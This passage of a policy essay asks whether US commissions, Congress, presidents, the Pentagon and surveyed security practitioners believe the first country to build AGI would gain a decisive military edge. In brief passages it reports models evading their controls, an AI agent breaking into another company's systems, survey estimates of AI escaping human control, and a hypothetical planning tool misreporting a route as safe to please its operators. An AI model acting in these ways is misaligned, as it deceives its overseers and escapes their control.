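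Ball's main objection was to the nuclear analogy. Like Vaynman and Volpe, he thought AGI might resemble electricity more than a bomb, and a "Manhattan Project" for electricity would have been an odd idea. He also doubted that the United States would win a race run by governments, because China could build power stations and substations quickly and combine its chips in one enormous data centre, although it hadn't yet tried to. The commission did not discuss who would lead the American programme, whether rival companies would have to merge, or whether their many foreign employees could stay.

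AI has since improved much faster than Ball expected. He thought the next generation of large models would disappoint, and wondered whether $100 billion data centres would ever be necessary. But his questions about the military argument don't depend on this forecast, and the commission could have answered them in 2024.

The report also referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI a closed model when it is a company. These mistakes suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge had checked the text, but they have little bearing on whether AGI would change the balance of power.

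The lack of evidence for Helberg's claim about China is a more serious problem. China's government said in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its plan set targets for the size of the AI industry and did not describe a race to build AGI. Chinese leaders might still have been racing in 2024, since a seven-year-old public document is weak evidence of what they privately wanted by then.

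The commissioners receive classified briefings, so they could have had secret evidence of a race, but Kuiken's remarks to Axios suggest that the recommendation was a precaution. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on American intelligence agencies to warn them that China was ahead. This is a defensible argument for acting before there is evidence of a race. The original Manhattan Project began partly because scientists feared a German bomb, and the Allies learned only late in the war how little progress Germany had made. But if the commissioners reasoned this way, their recommendation is better evidence of their attitude to risk than of China's plans.

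DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and powerful model, in January 2025, two months after the report. Schriver told Axios that the timing was helpful because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. DeepSeek's success showed that a Chinese company could get close to the best American models, but not that the Chinese state was trying to reach AGI first or expected AGI to win a war.

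A later research paper by the commission's own staff, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), gives a different account of Chinese policy. It describes a strategy of spreading AI through the whole economy. Chinese companies give away capable models, which factories and robots then use, and the data from that use helps improve the next models. Luong contrasts this with a bet on "a single breakthrough model". She also notes that the Chinese term often translated as AGI refers in official documents to broadly capable AI, which need not match human intelligence. She leaves open whether China prefers spreading AI through the economy or has adapted to a shortage of advanced chips.

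Luong still thinks the contest over AI will shape the global balance of power for decades. But if she is right about Chinese policy, a crash programme to build AGI would do little about the lead China is seeking, which rests on factories and industrial data. In April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gave a similar account to a House committee on competition with China. He said that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan, 2026).

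### What the commission recommended next

The commission did not publicly repeat its proposal a year later. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), which all 12 members approved, made 28 recommendations, and none of the public ones mentions AGI. The top recommendation was to have a single agency run export controls and sanctions. The commission also wanted cloud rental to replace sales of AI chips to China, so that the United States could keep control of the hardware and watch for military users.

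One recommendation is classified, however. It concerns "U.S.-China advanced technology competition" and is among the ten that the commissioners considered most important. It might be a new version of the AGI programme or something else, so the commission may not have lost interest.

USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) repeats some of the language of the AGI debate in a proposal about quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption that governments and banks use. The proposal calls for a "Quantum First" national goal by 2030. The commission "presumes" that China is racing to build a code-breaking quantum computer and is probably hiding its best work. It warns that a first-mover advantage "could yield irreversible strategic consequences". It also expects whoever leads in quantum computing "(and artificial intelligence)" to gain an "asymmetric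 and likely persistent advantage in intelligence and targeting". This parenthetical mention is the closest the list comes to describing a lasting military lead from AI.

In the same list, the commission warns that without immediate action on robots and other autonomous systems, the United States will cede an advantage that "may prove impossible to recover". The commissioners may sincerely believe each such warning, but they seem to argue this way for many technologies, including quantum computers. Their talk of a race to AGI is therefore weaker evidence that they believe AGI is special.

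When the commission published its next report, on 18 November 2026, Schriver was its chair and Kuiken its vice chair. The chapter on AI is about China's attempt to control every layer of the technology, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the 30 recommendations and mentions no AGI programme. According to Radio Free Asia, the commission wants independent security checks before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models (models that users can download and run themselves) in critical infrastructure or national security work. It also wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales won't use up manufacturing capacity that America needs. These proposals address dependence and cyber risk, and would make sense even to someone who thought AGI was decades away.

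Private spending may have weakened the case for a government programme. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, mostly in AI. That is roughly ten times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. A commissioner who still believed that the United States had to reach AGI first could reasonably think that these companies no longer needed funding from Congress, and worry more about chips reaching China.

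### Other warnings to Washington

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also urged the government to take AGI seriously, in a memo on AGI to the incoming Trump administration. Like the commission, it is close to both the technology industry and the defence establishment, so its agreement adds less support than an independent assessment would.

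Mark Beall, who worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, has warned that the winner could gain a permanent advantage. That is a much stronger claim than Kuiken's, because the leader would have to stop its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons, from ever catching up. In Senate testimony, Mitre raised only the possibility of a decisive weapon.

Advisers variously told Congress that AGI might bring a useful lead, a decisive weapon or permanent supremacy. As early as November 2024, critics pointed out that the commission had published no evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Setting up a committee to study the question was a natural response.

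### Congress orders a study

In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced S. 2604, a bill to create a Pentagon steering committee named after artificial general intelligence. Congress adopted the idea in Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy, but called the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

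Despite the change of name, section 1535 still tells the committee to study the technical paths that might lead to AGI and how far America's rivals have progressed along them. Two of the Pentagon's most senior officials, the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, lead the committee. It must also consider how the department should adopt and govern such systems and manage their risks. Its report is due by 31 January 2027.

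The new name may have made the committee easier to support for lawmakers who thought AGI was science fiction, since studying the future of AI is less controversial. Or the drafters may simply have wanted a title that also covered very capable systems that fall short of AGI. Either way, the committee's duties are a better guide than its name to what Congress thinks. They show that the drafters considered AGI possible enough, and soon enough, to justify some of very senior officials' time.

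The duties don't show that Congress expects AGI to be decisive. Congress asked how rivals were progressing, which suggests that it didn't think it knew. A legislator could sensibly vote for a study whether they put the chance that AGI would decide a war at 2 percent or 60 percent, because a study is cheap and the vote wouldn't reveal their estimate. The committee was also a small part of a huge act that covered weapons, pay and military bases.

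In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress chose the study over the commission's programme. This is evidence that Congress was uncertain but concerned enough to want an answer within about a year. A vote for the programme would have revealed more about what Congress believed, because the programme would have committed a great deal of money and put AI ahead of other defence orders. Someone who saw only a 2 percent chance would have had good reason to hesitate.

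The Pentagon's committee could still lead to something larger, as the Manhattan Project also grew out of a committee. President Franklin Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium in 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The committee's first grant for experiments was $6,000. The full programme began in 1942, after further studies had persuaded officials that a bomb was feasible and the United States had entered the war. If the Pentagon's committee reports that AGI is close and that a rival might build it first, Congress will have to decide how much to spend in response.

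## What do American presidents and the Pentagon say and order?

Presidents and defence secretaries can set policy on military AI without waiting for Congress or its committee. Between October 2024 and June 2026 they issued four main texts on it: a memorandum from President Biden, an action plan and a memorandum from President Trump, and a strategy from the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. All four support the first two of the five claims, that AI matters to armed forces and that leading in it matters. The claim that AGI would be decisive is much harder to find in them.

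### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. Its "fundamental premise", according to the White House fact sheet issued with it, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), is that progress at the frontier of AI would soon have significant implications for national security. An official could accept that premise while expecting AI to bring anything from better translation software to the ability to carry out a disarming first strike.

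Biden used the phrase "decisive edge" to describe radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion, not AI. The Soviet Union had its own nuclear-powered submarines within a few years of the first American one, so such an edge doesn't have to last or leave a rival defenceless. Biden warned that the United States "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" if it was slow to use AI. He thought AI might keep becoming more powerful and general-purpose, but he didn't describe a point at which one country would have won.

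Biden's orders treated very capable AI largely as a danger to test for. He gave the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, 180 days to examine at least two frontier models before their release, if the developers agreed. The institute would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. It would also test whether they could automate the development of other dangerous models, a hazard that resembles the process Aschenbrenner expects to turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

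Biden also told agencies to protect American models from theft and the State Department to plan how the country would promote international norms for AI, including how to deal with competitors. He could have given all these orders just to keep a valuable lead. If he had thought the lead would be decisive, he would probably have wanted more than voluntary tests.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the policy that day in a speech at the National Defense University. He worried that America could have the best models and still lose its advantage because rivals deployed theirs faster. This implies that reaching AGI first wouldn't be enough to keep that advantage, which is almost the reverse of the fear that drives a race to AGI.

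In March 2025, after leaving office, Biden's special adviser on AI, Ben Buchanan, told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that he expected something like AGI within about four years, and that profound military and intelligence capabilities would follow. He considered American leadership in AI fundamental to national security. Buchanan accepted much of the timing in claim five, but "profound" capabilities could fall well short of decisive ones.

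### A race for the largest "ecosystem"

In January 2025 Trump told officials to end Biden's measures for regulating AI, although NSM-25 remained in effect until June 2026. The White House set out Trump's own approach in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). It opens with a quotation from Trump, who says that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power" and that the United States must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

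The ellipsis in this quotation makes it sound closer to claim four than it is. Trump's full sentence, from a January 2025 order on his council of science advisers, names quantum computing and advanced biotechnology as well as AI. The congressional commission on China later made a claim about several technologies at once too, when it warned of irreversible consequences from quantum computers. "Technological dominance" also covers much more than weapons.

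The plan's introduction, quoted by Asia Times, says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". An ecosystem includes companies, chips, models and the people who use them. It grows gradually as it gains customers, and a rival with a smaller one still has some AI capability. The introduction also compares the contest to the space race. The United States put people on the Moon first, in 1969, but that did not make the Soviet nuclear arsenal any less dangerous to it.

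According to Klare (2026), *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the White House believed at the time that leaving AI companies alone would help America win. That approach makes sense for a contest over markets and standards, but it would have been strange if the president thought the companies were about to build a weapon no rival could counter.

In November 2025, Trump created the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that gives scientists AI tools, data and supercomputers. His order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. It placed the country in a "decisive race", according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. The commission had wanted a Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, whereas Trump's programme uses AI to speed up other research. It is closer to the Los Alamos argument that faster science will produce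 new weapons faster. The phrase "decisive race" also doesn't necessarily refer to war, since a race can be decisive for an industry or a generation of scientists.

### "Speed wins" at the Pentagon

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed the Pentagon's AI strategy, Department of War (2026), on 9 January 2026. He predicted that AI would change the character of military affairs over the next decade, and ordered every part of the department to become "AI-first". Seven projects are meant to set the pace for the rest of the department. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target. GenAI.mil gives leading commercial models to the department's three million soldiers and civilian staff.

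Open Arsenal is the most relevant to whether AI could produce a sudden military lead. It is meant to turn intelligence about an enemy's technology into weapons "in hours not years". That is plausible for software, and perhaps for modifying a small drone. If it ever worked for missiles or submarines, Aschenbrenner's forecast would look much less extreme, but Hegseth did not set that goal in the public text.

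Hegseth used the language of racing throughout, including the phrase "AI arms race". But he expected "a race for the foreseeable future", whereas claim four implies that somebody would win. In an open-ended race, the side that updates its systems faster keeps gaining small advantages and can lose them if it slows down. Hegseth used the word "decisive" for how quickly units learn and how widely they adopt new tools.

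One of his targets also fits poorly with claim four. He wants the military to be using the newest models within 30 days of their public release. By then, anyone with access, perhaps including people who work for a rival government, could have been using them for up to a month. A Pentagon that expected a model to win wars would want it before the public got it, and might not want the public to have it at all.

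Hegseth also told his commanders that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment. AI researchers use the word to mean making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A badly aligned planning tool might report that a route was safe because its operators seemed to want that answer, or it might carry out an order in a way they would not have allowed. But in large organisations, alignment often means agreement between offices, and Hegseth writes elsewhere of guidance that "aligns" with his directives. If he meant that here, he was telling commanders not to wait for everyone to sign off.

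The researchers' meaning seems more likely, because people rarely talk about the "risks" of imperfect agreement between offices. He probably didn't mean a model's political views, because he deals with those separately by banning ideological "tuning". But he then attacks delays from testing and certification, which would fit either of the first two meanings. Under either one, the instruction in practice is to put the system into use and fix it later.

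That judgement depends on whether waiting or moving fast would lead to more deaths on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six more months of testing would remove the faults from an air-defence system, that there is a 5 percent chance of war during those months, and that the system would save 2,000 lives in that war. Waiting would then lead to 100 deaths on average. If the faults would kill 20 people in accidents, it is better to move fast. But if there is also a 1 percent chance that a fault starts a war that kills 100,000 people, using the system early would lead to another 1,000 deaths on average, and waiting would be much better.

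Hegseth's rule therefore assumes that the worst failures are very unlikely or fairly small. That may be reasonable for an assistant that drafts supply orders, but it is much less reasonable for AGI, because a system able to defeat a great power could also do enormous damage if it pursued the wrong goal. Hegseth was writing about using models that companies had already released, so his rule is weak evidence of what he would do in a race to AGI.

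### The order on cyber defence

Trump signed two directives in early June 2026. The first, on 2 June, was the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Earlier that year, the American AI company Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model very good at finding flaws in software. According to Klare, Anthropic and the administration at first tried to restrict access to it.

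Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, uses a classified test to decide which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, some of whom would use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the period in an earlier draft was 90 days.

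This order deals with something close to Mitre's example of a wonder weapon, an AI that finds flaws faster than an enemy can repair them. To help defenders, Trump ordered officials to set up a clearinghouse that finds flaws and coordinates repairs, and the early access gives government engineers a head start. But he kept the scheme voluntary and ruled out any licensing requirement. Letting developers decide whether the government sees a model first would be a large risk if he thought the model could disarm a great power.

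### "A decisive and enduring AI advantage"

On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25. In it he promised to "secure a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". "Decisive" and "enduring" are almost the same adjectives as in claim four, and the adversaries presumably include nuclear powers. A reader could easily conclude from that sentence alone that the president expects AI to decide wars.

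The rest of the memorandum makes this reading less likely. It never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and Trump takes his definition of AI from an existing law, which covers ordinary systems that make predictions or recommendations. An "AI advantage" most naturally means a lead in AI itself, just as a naval advantage means a better navy. The United States has had the stronger navy for decades and still can't dictate terms to Russia. Trump also wants to "maintain" technical overmatch, so he thinks the country already has it, yet China and Russia still deter the United States.

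Trump expects the advantage to come from the efforts described in the memorandum, most of which concern buying and using software. Agencies had 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers. The purpose was to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the often worse AI available to national security staff. He also ordered new testing methods, a training curriculum, a plan for secure computing centres and a reserve of outside experts. He asked the Energy Department to apply the Genesis Mission to national security.

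Officials seem to have worried mainly about slow adoption. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a growing view in the White House that security agencies were taking too long to adopt frontier models. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also thinks his department has historically used too little AI. Sullivan had the same worry in 2024, and it persisted after a change of president that ended much of the rest of Biden's policy.

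Some of the orders would matter more if AGI were decisive. Trump told agencies to help "willing" companies protect their models from theft and from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's outputs. He also made foreign AI a priority for the intelligence agencies. A government that feared a Chinese AGI would want both measures, but so would a government that wanted to protect an export industry and learn how well Chinese drones recognise tanks. In section 1535, Congress had asked more specifically how far rivals had progressed towards AGI.

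The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September. NSM-25 had a classified annex too, partly about countering an adversary's use of AI, and Hegseth's strategy mentions secret projects in its own annex. So we can't rule out from the public texts a hidden AGI programme, or a plan for what to do if China gets there first. Officials who held claim four would have a good reason to put it in an annex, but they would also put more ordinary secrets there, such as how they use AI to intercept messages.

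The public memorandum doesn't mention AGI, but the annex might, so the omission is only slight evidence that Trump's officials don't expect AGI to be decisive. The orders are better evidence, because many agencies have to spend time and money carrying them out. They would help armed forces that expected to compete with China for decades, and they contain no public plan for a sudden change in the balance of power.

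### How cautious are the June directives?

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a move away from cautious governance and towards rapid adoption. The privacy group EPIC describes the same shift and objects to it in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Biden's policy came with a framework that banned some uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for others, and Trump did not replace it with a similar one. Klare, by contrast, sees the June directives as a turn towards caution after reports that advanced models had evaded their controls.

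Trump's memorandum has fewer safeguards than Biden's policy but more than the Action Plan or Hegseth's strategy. In it, Trump requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". He defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system.

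Five months after Hegseth told commanders that slowness was the greater risk, the president asked for both speed and something like alignment. He told agencies to revise their policies to match the memorandum and to do more research on steerability. He didn't say whether speed or alignment should take priority if a useful new model failed its tests during a crisis, so Hegseth's statement may still be the clearest guidance commanders have on that question.

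The memorandum also requires contracts to prevent any company from disabling or secretly changing an AI system that the armed forces depend on, a concern that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had sharpened. This gives officials more power over the models they already use, but none over the more capable models that companies are still developing, among which AGI would presumably first appear.

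### Advisers who disagree about AGI

Trump's advisers have disagreed about AGI more openly than these documents suggest. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that people had been wrong to predict a rapid take-off to AGI, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. He observed that several companies' models had instead clustered at about the same level, and he welcomed the competition. If rivals always catch up this quickly, no country gets a decisive and lasting advantage.

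AI has improved very quickly since then, but the models could still be close to one another in ability. Experts soon realised that other companies, including some in China, had or would soon have abilities like those of Mythos. Klare quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official responsible for cyber policy, who thought China might be closer to its own Mythos than many American policymakers hoped. This supports Sacks's view of the size of the lead, but it doesn't address Aschenbrenner's argument that a short lead could be enough.

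In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Vice President JD Vance asked whether Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI if the United States paused AI development and China didn't. That fear is hard to reconcile with Sacks's confidence. It is also close to claim four, since an enslaved country can't resist, and few senior officials have publicly come as close. But Vance was asking a question and didn't explain how this would happen. He may have been thinking of conquest, or of a country that depends on Chinese systems for its news, work and shopping.

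Sacks and Vance could both support the Action Plan because a fast-moving American industry is useful whether the danger is Chinese rule or the loss of some customers to Chinese companies. This may be one reason the official texts discuss leadership much more than what the leading country could do to its rivals.

### What Trump said in the autumn of 2026

On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. We can infer little from this about what he expects from AI in war, because someone can be certain that people will stay in control of AI and also expect it to defeat their enemies. Claim four is easier to believe for someone who thinks AGI would reliably obey its owner.

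Two weeks later, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications (Mills 2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*). It is now the government's preferred term for AI of any kind (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), so it would cover even a spam filter. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition. The order makes it much harder to look for evidence about superintelligence in American documents, but the June memorandum came before the change, so the absence of the word there is still informative.

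The new term explains the name of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. It is a task force that coordinates the government's work on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), although its name sounds like a branch of the armed forces. Trump wants it to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. It will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations, among others. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers it would have.

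Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, and Emil Michael represents the Pentagon. The Associated Press also names the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles competition and consumer protection, and of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that Trump is worried about foreign rivals, but the group could work on fraud and hiring as easily as on war.

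In the announcement, Trump wrote that many people consider the technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. The Industrial Revolution gave Britain great military power, but over decades, and other countries industrialised too. The internet reached America's rivals within a few years. Both comparisons suggest something like Vaynman and Volpe's picture of AI as a new kind of electricity, although Trump may only have meant that AI is very important.

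By early November his tone about the dangers had changed. Reuters reported that he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His concern about China hardly changed over these months. If he believed that a lead of a few months would decide the contest permanently, he should have objected to any guardrail that let China get even slightly ahead. His condition was looser, but we can't tell from one remark about regulation how large a Chinese lead he would accept.

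## What do American security practitioners say in confidence?

People answering a confidential survey have less reason to bluff than Trump did when he talked about guardrails in public, where voters, companies and Chinese officials could hear him. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published a survey of 111 national security practitioners and experts. Most of them expected AGI by the early 2030s, and a majority thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. But the published results don't include a question about whether the first country with AGI would gain a decisive advantage, so we can only infer their views on this from their other answers.

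### Who answered

For the survey in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked people to suggest others. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey, 16 in an interview and the rest online. IST offered each of them $150.

Eighty-seven percent of the respondents had served in the US government or still did. Their median service was ten years, and nearly a quarter had served 20 or more. Among those with government experience, 47 percent had worked at the Pentagon, 36 percent at the State Department and 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council staff. The group included former under secretaries and retired lieutenant generals. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who worked on the survey,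 said that many respondents were still in government and that her institute had found such people very hard to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

IST used a convenience sample, asking people it could reach rather than drawing names at random. More than 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. An officer who runs a supply depot and rarely thinks about AI probably didn't get an invitation, and would have had less reason to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the questions. The results therefore probably overstate how much the wider establishment thinks about AGI. All respondents were based in the United States, so the results don't show what Chinese officials believe.

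Small differences between the answers also mean little. Even a random sample of 111 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. For the questions that only 42 people answered, it would be about 15 points.

The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, also hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters don't determine its conclusions, and I see no sign that the answers were steered. But the choice of topics may reflect the sponsor's interests, since several questions concern catastrophe and loss of control.

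### AGI by 2032

The survey defined "AGI-like" systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems as significantly surpassing humans in all of them. The median forecast for AGI-like systems was 2032. Sixty-three percent of respondents expected them by that year, and 80 percent by 2035. The median respondent was 90 percent confident of AGI by 2040, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

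The median estimate for the transition to superintelligence was 2038, although 20 respondents said it would never happen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the gap between AGI and superintelligence as about five years, while the two medians are six years apart. Both figures could be right, because the median of respondents' individual gaps need not equal the difference between the medians.

These dates lend some support to the timing in claim five, since six years is very little time for a navy that needs eleven to build its first Columbia-class submarine. But the gap between AGI and ASI counts against claim four, because Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of months would be decisive needs a much faster transition. If the transition takes five years, a rival that reaches AGI a year after the leader will have four years to use its own AGI before the leader gets superintelligence. Some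 respondents, however, expected a much faster transition than the median.

The forecasts may already be out of date. The survey opened shortly after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and closed just before the public learned that an AI agent from OpenAI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Several respondents wrote that their timelines had shortened in recent months.

Respondents were also unsure that people would stay in control. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. The press release misstates this result by saying that 33 percent of respondents "expected that scenario". At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili went further and called respondents "very confident" that it would happen, which the median doesn't support.

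An AGI that escapes its owner's control gives that owner little military advantage, so someone who sees a one in three chance of losing control has a reason to doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain anything from it. They might still want to stop China from building it, since a Chinese AGI that escaped could harm Americans too.

### Escalation, command and deterrence

When the researchers asked how AI would affect the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 54 percent said it would increase the risk and 7 percent said it would reduce it. Another 27 percent were uncertain. Most of the 12 percent who chose "Other" said the effect depended on several things, including which country held the advantage.

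A respondent could expect more escalation because one side might attack to stop the other from getting AGI first, or because they feared the kind of automated "flash war" that Brundage describes. The answers about military AI fit the second explanation better. Respondents ranked their top three concerns, with three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. The concern with the highest average score was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could handle, and 62 percent put it in their top three. Lethal weapons that act without human authorisation came second, and the fear that an adversary's AI would erode American technological superiority came third.

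Third place shows that many respondents took the loss of America's lead seriously, which supports claim two, but not how large a loss they had in mind. An adversary could "degrade" American superiority by building slightly better drones or by making the American nuclear arsenal useless. The ranking could also undercount believers in decisive advantage, because someone sure that the United States would get AGI first might not rank this concern at all. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have raised the ranking of those near the top of the list.

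Respondents were even less sure about how AI would change conflict. The largest group, 32 percent, said they didn't know. Another 23 percent expected new conflict between great powers, 19 percent expected more frequent regional conflicts, and 15 percent expected no significant change. That last group could hardly have thought that AGI would arrive by 2032 and decide wars, unless they were thinking only of the next few years.

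The 42 people who answered the nuclear questions were mostly experts on defence or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of these, 76 percent expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, and 12 percent expected no significant change. Those who expected an effect may not share Aschenbrenner's view that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, since better early warning that makes both sides safer would also count as an effect. In their written answers, respondents disagreed about whether AI would strengthen deterrence.

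The practitioners mostly feared an accident. When they ranked the risks that AI poses to nuclear weapons systems, 62 percent put wrong or ambiguous recommendations from AI in their top three. The same share chose automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, in a crisis with little time to decide. Some worried that a weaker country, afraid of losing its weapons in a first strike, would build an automatic launch system that then malfunctioned. This worry comes closest to the argument between Aschenbrenner and Fearon, because a rival's AI could be what makes the weaker country fear a first strike. But the danger they described was a mistaken launch by a country that still had its weapons.

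A separate set of questions on cybersecurity also drew 42 respondents. Of these, 57 percent thought AI would tilt the balance towards attackers, though 88 percent expected significant or transformational gains for defence. One wrote that AI would be "highly efficient at finding and exploiting the gaps endemic to most organizations". Respondents considered small operators of water, power and municipal systems the most exposed. An attack on those operators could do great harm, but it would fall far short of Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike".

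### How much risk is AI leadership worth?

The researchers asked what level of catastrophic risk would be tolerable in exchange for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI, the question that comes closest to measuring how much respondents valued being first. The most common answer, given by 35 percent of respondents, was a risk of less than 1 percent. Another 26 percent would accept a risk of 5 percent or more, including 12 percent who would accept 20 percent or more. A further 24 percent were too uncertain to name a figure. In a related question, a catastrophe meant more than 10 million deaths.

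Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks leading in AI would reduce the chance of Chinese domination from 30 percent to 10 percent, and considers domination as bad as the catastrophe. That official should accept up to a 20 percent risk of catastrophe to lead. Someone who would accept less than 1 percent must think leadership achieves much less, or the catastrophe would be much worse than domination.

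The most common answer fits poorly with the idea that national survival depends on winning the race, though it doesn't rule it out. Because the question combined economic and strategic benefits, the 12 percent with the highest limit could include people who expect AI to cure most diseases as well as people who hold claim four.

The researchers then compared each person's limit with that person's estimate of the actual risk by 2050, but only 56 respondents gave both figures. Of these, 45 percent put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16 percent in the same range and 39 percent in a lower one. The report's summary correctly says that 61 percent placed the risk "at or above" their limit. Elsewhere, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that most experts think the risk exceeds their limit, but only about 25 of the 56 put it in a higher range.

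Respondents also chose which kind of AI system they would prioritise. Only 10 percent picked systems that were both general-purpose and highly autonomous. General-purpose systems with low autonomy and narrow systems with high autonomy each got 28 percent, and narrow systems with low autonomy got 22 percent. The share who wanted AGI could be higher than 10 percent, because the survey defined AGI by knowledge and intelligence and treated autonomy separately. A respondent who wanted an AGI that only answered questions could have picked the general-purpose, low-autonomy option. Together, the two general-purpose options got 38 percent.

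This is still weak support for a race. Someone certain that AGI would decide the next war would have a strong reason to prioritise general-purpose systems, even dangerous ones. On the choice between speed and safety, 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. The last two figures are too close to show which side was larger in the wider community.

A clearer majority, 61 percent, wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10 percent were opposed and 17 percent uncertain. Most of the 14 people who answered "Other" gave conditional support, and some doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement. This result is weak evidence on claim four, because someone who thought AGI would be decisive might want a treaty to stop China from getting it, or might oppose one because it would slow the United States down.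 The question was also about weapons, so respondents may have been thinking of drones rather than AGI.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give conflicting figures for confidence in ways to reduce catastrophic risk. In one place, they report that 79 percent had confidence in testing and evaluation and 74 percent in technical safeguards. In another, the figures are 74 and 69 percent. Testing ranks higher in both places. The researchers don't explain the difference, which may come from how they counted people who were unsure.

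### The missing question

In a foreword to the survey, IST's chief executive Philip Reiner and the retired general Jack Shanahan warn against treating AI as "a decisive, war-winning weapon" in one domain while dismissing it in another. The introduction cites Jervis on how misperception leads to conflict. But the published findings don't show how many respondents expected AI, or AGI, to be decisive.

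IST may have asked and not published the answer. The survey had more than 70 questions, and the report includes findings and charts but not the full questionnaire. IST has invited researchers to propose further analysis of the data, and they could check, for example, whether the respondents who expected AGI soonest were also the most worried about losing American superiority, or accepted the highest risk for the sake of leadership. If so, that would suggest that some respondents believed something like claim four.

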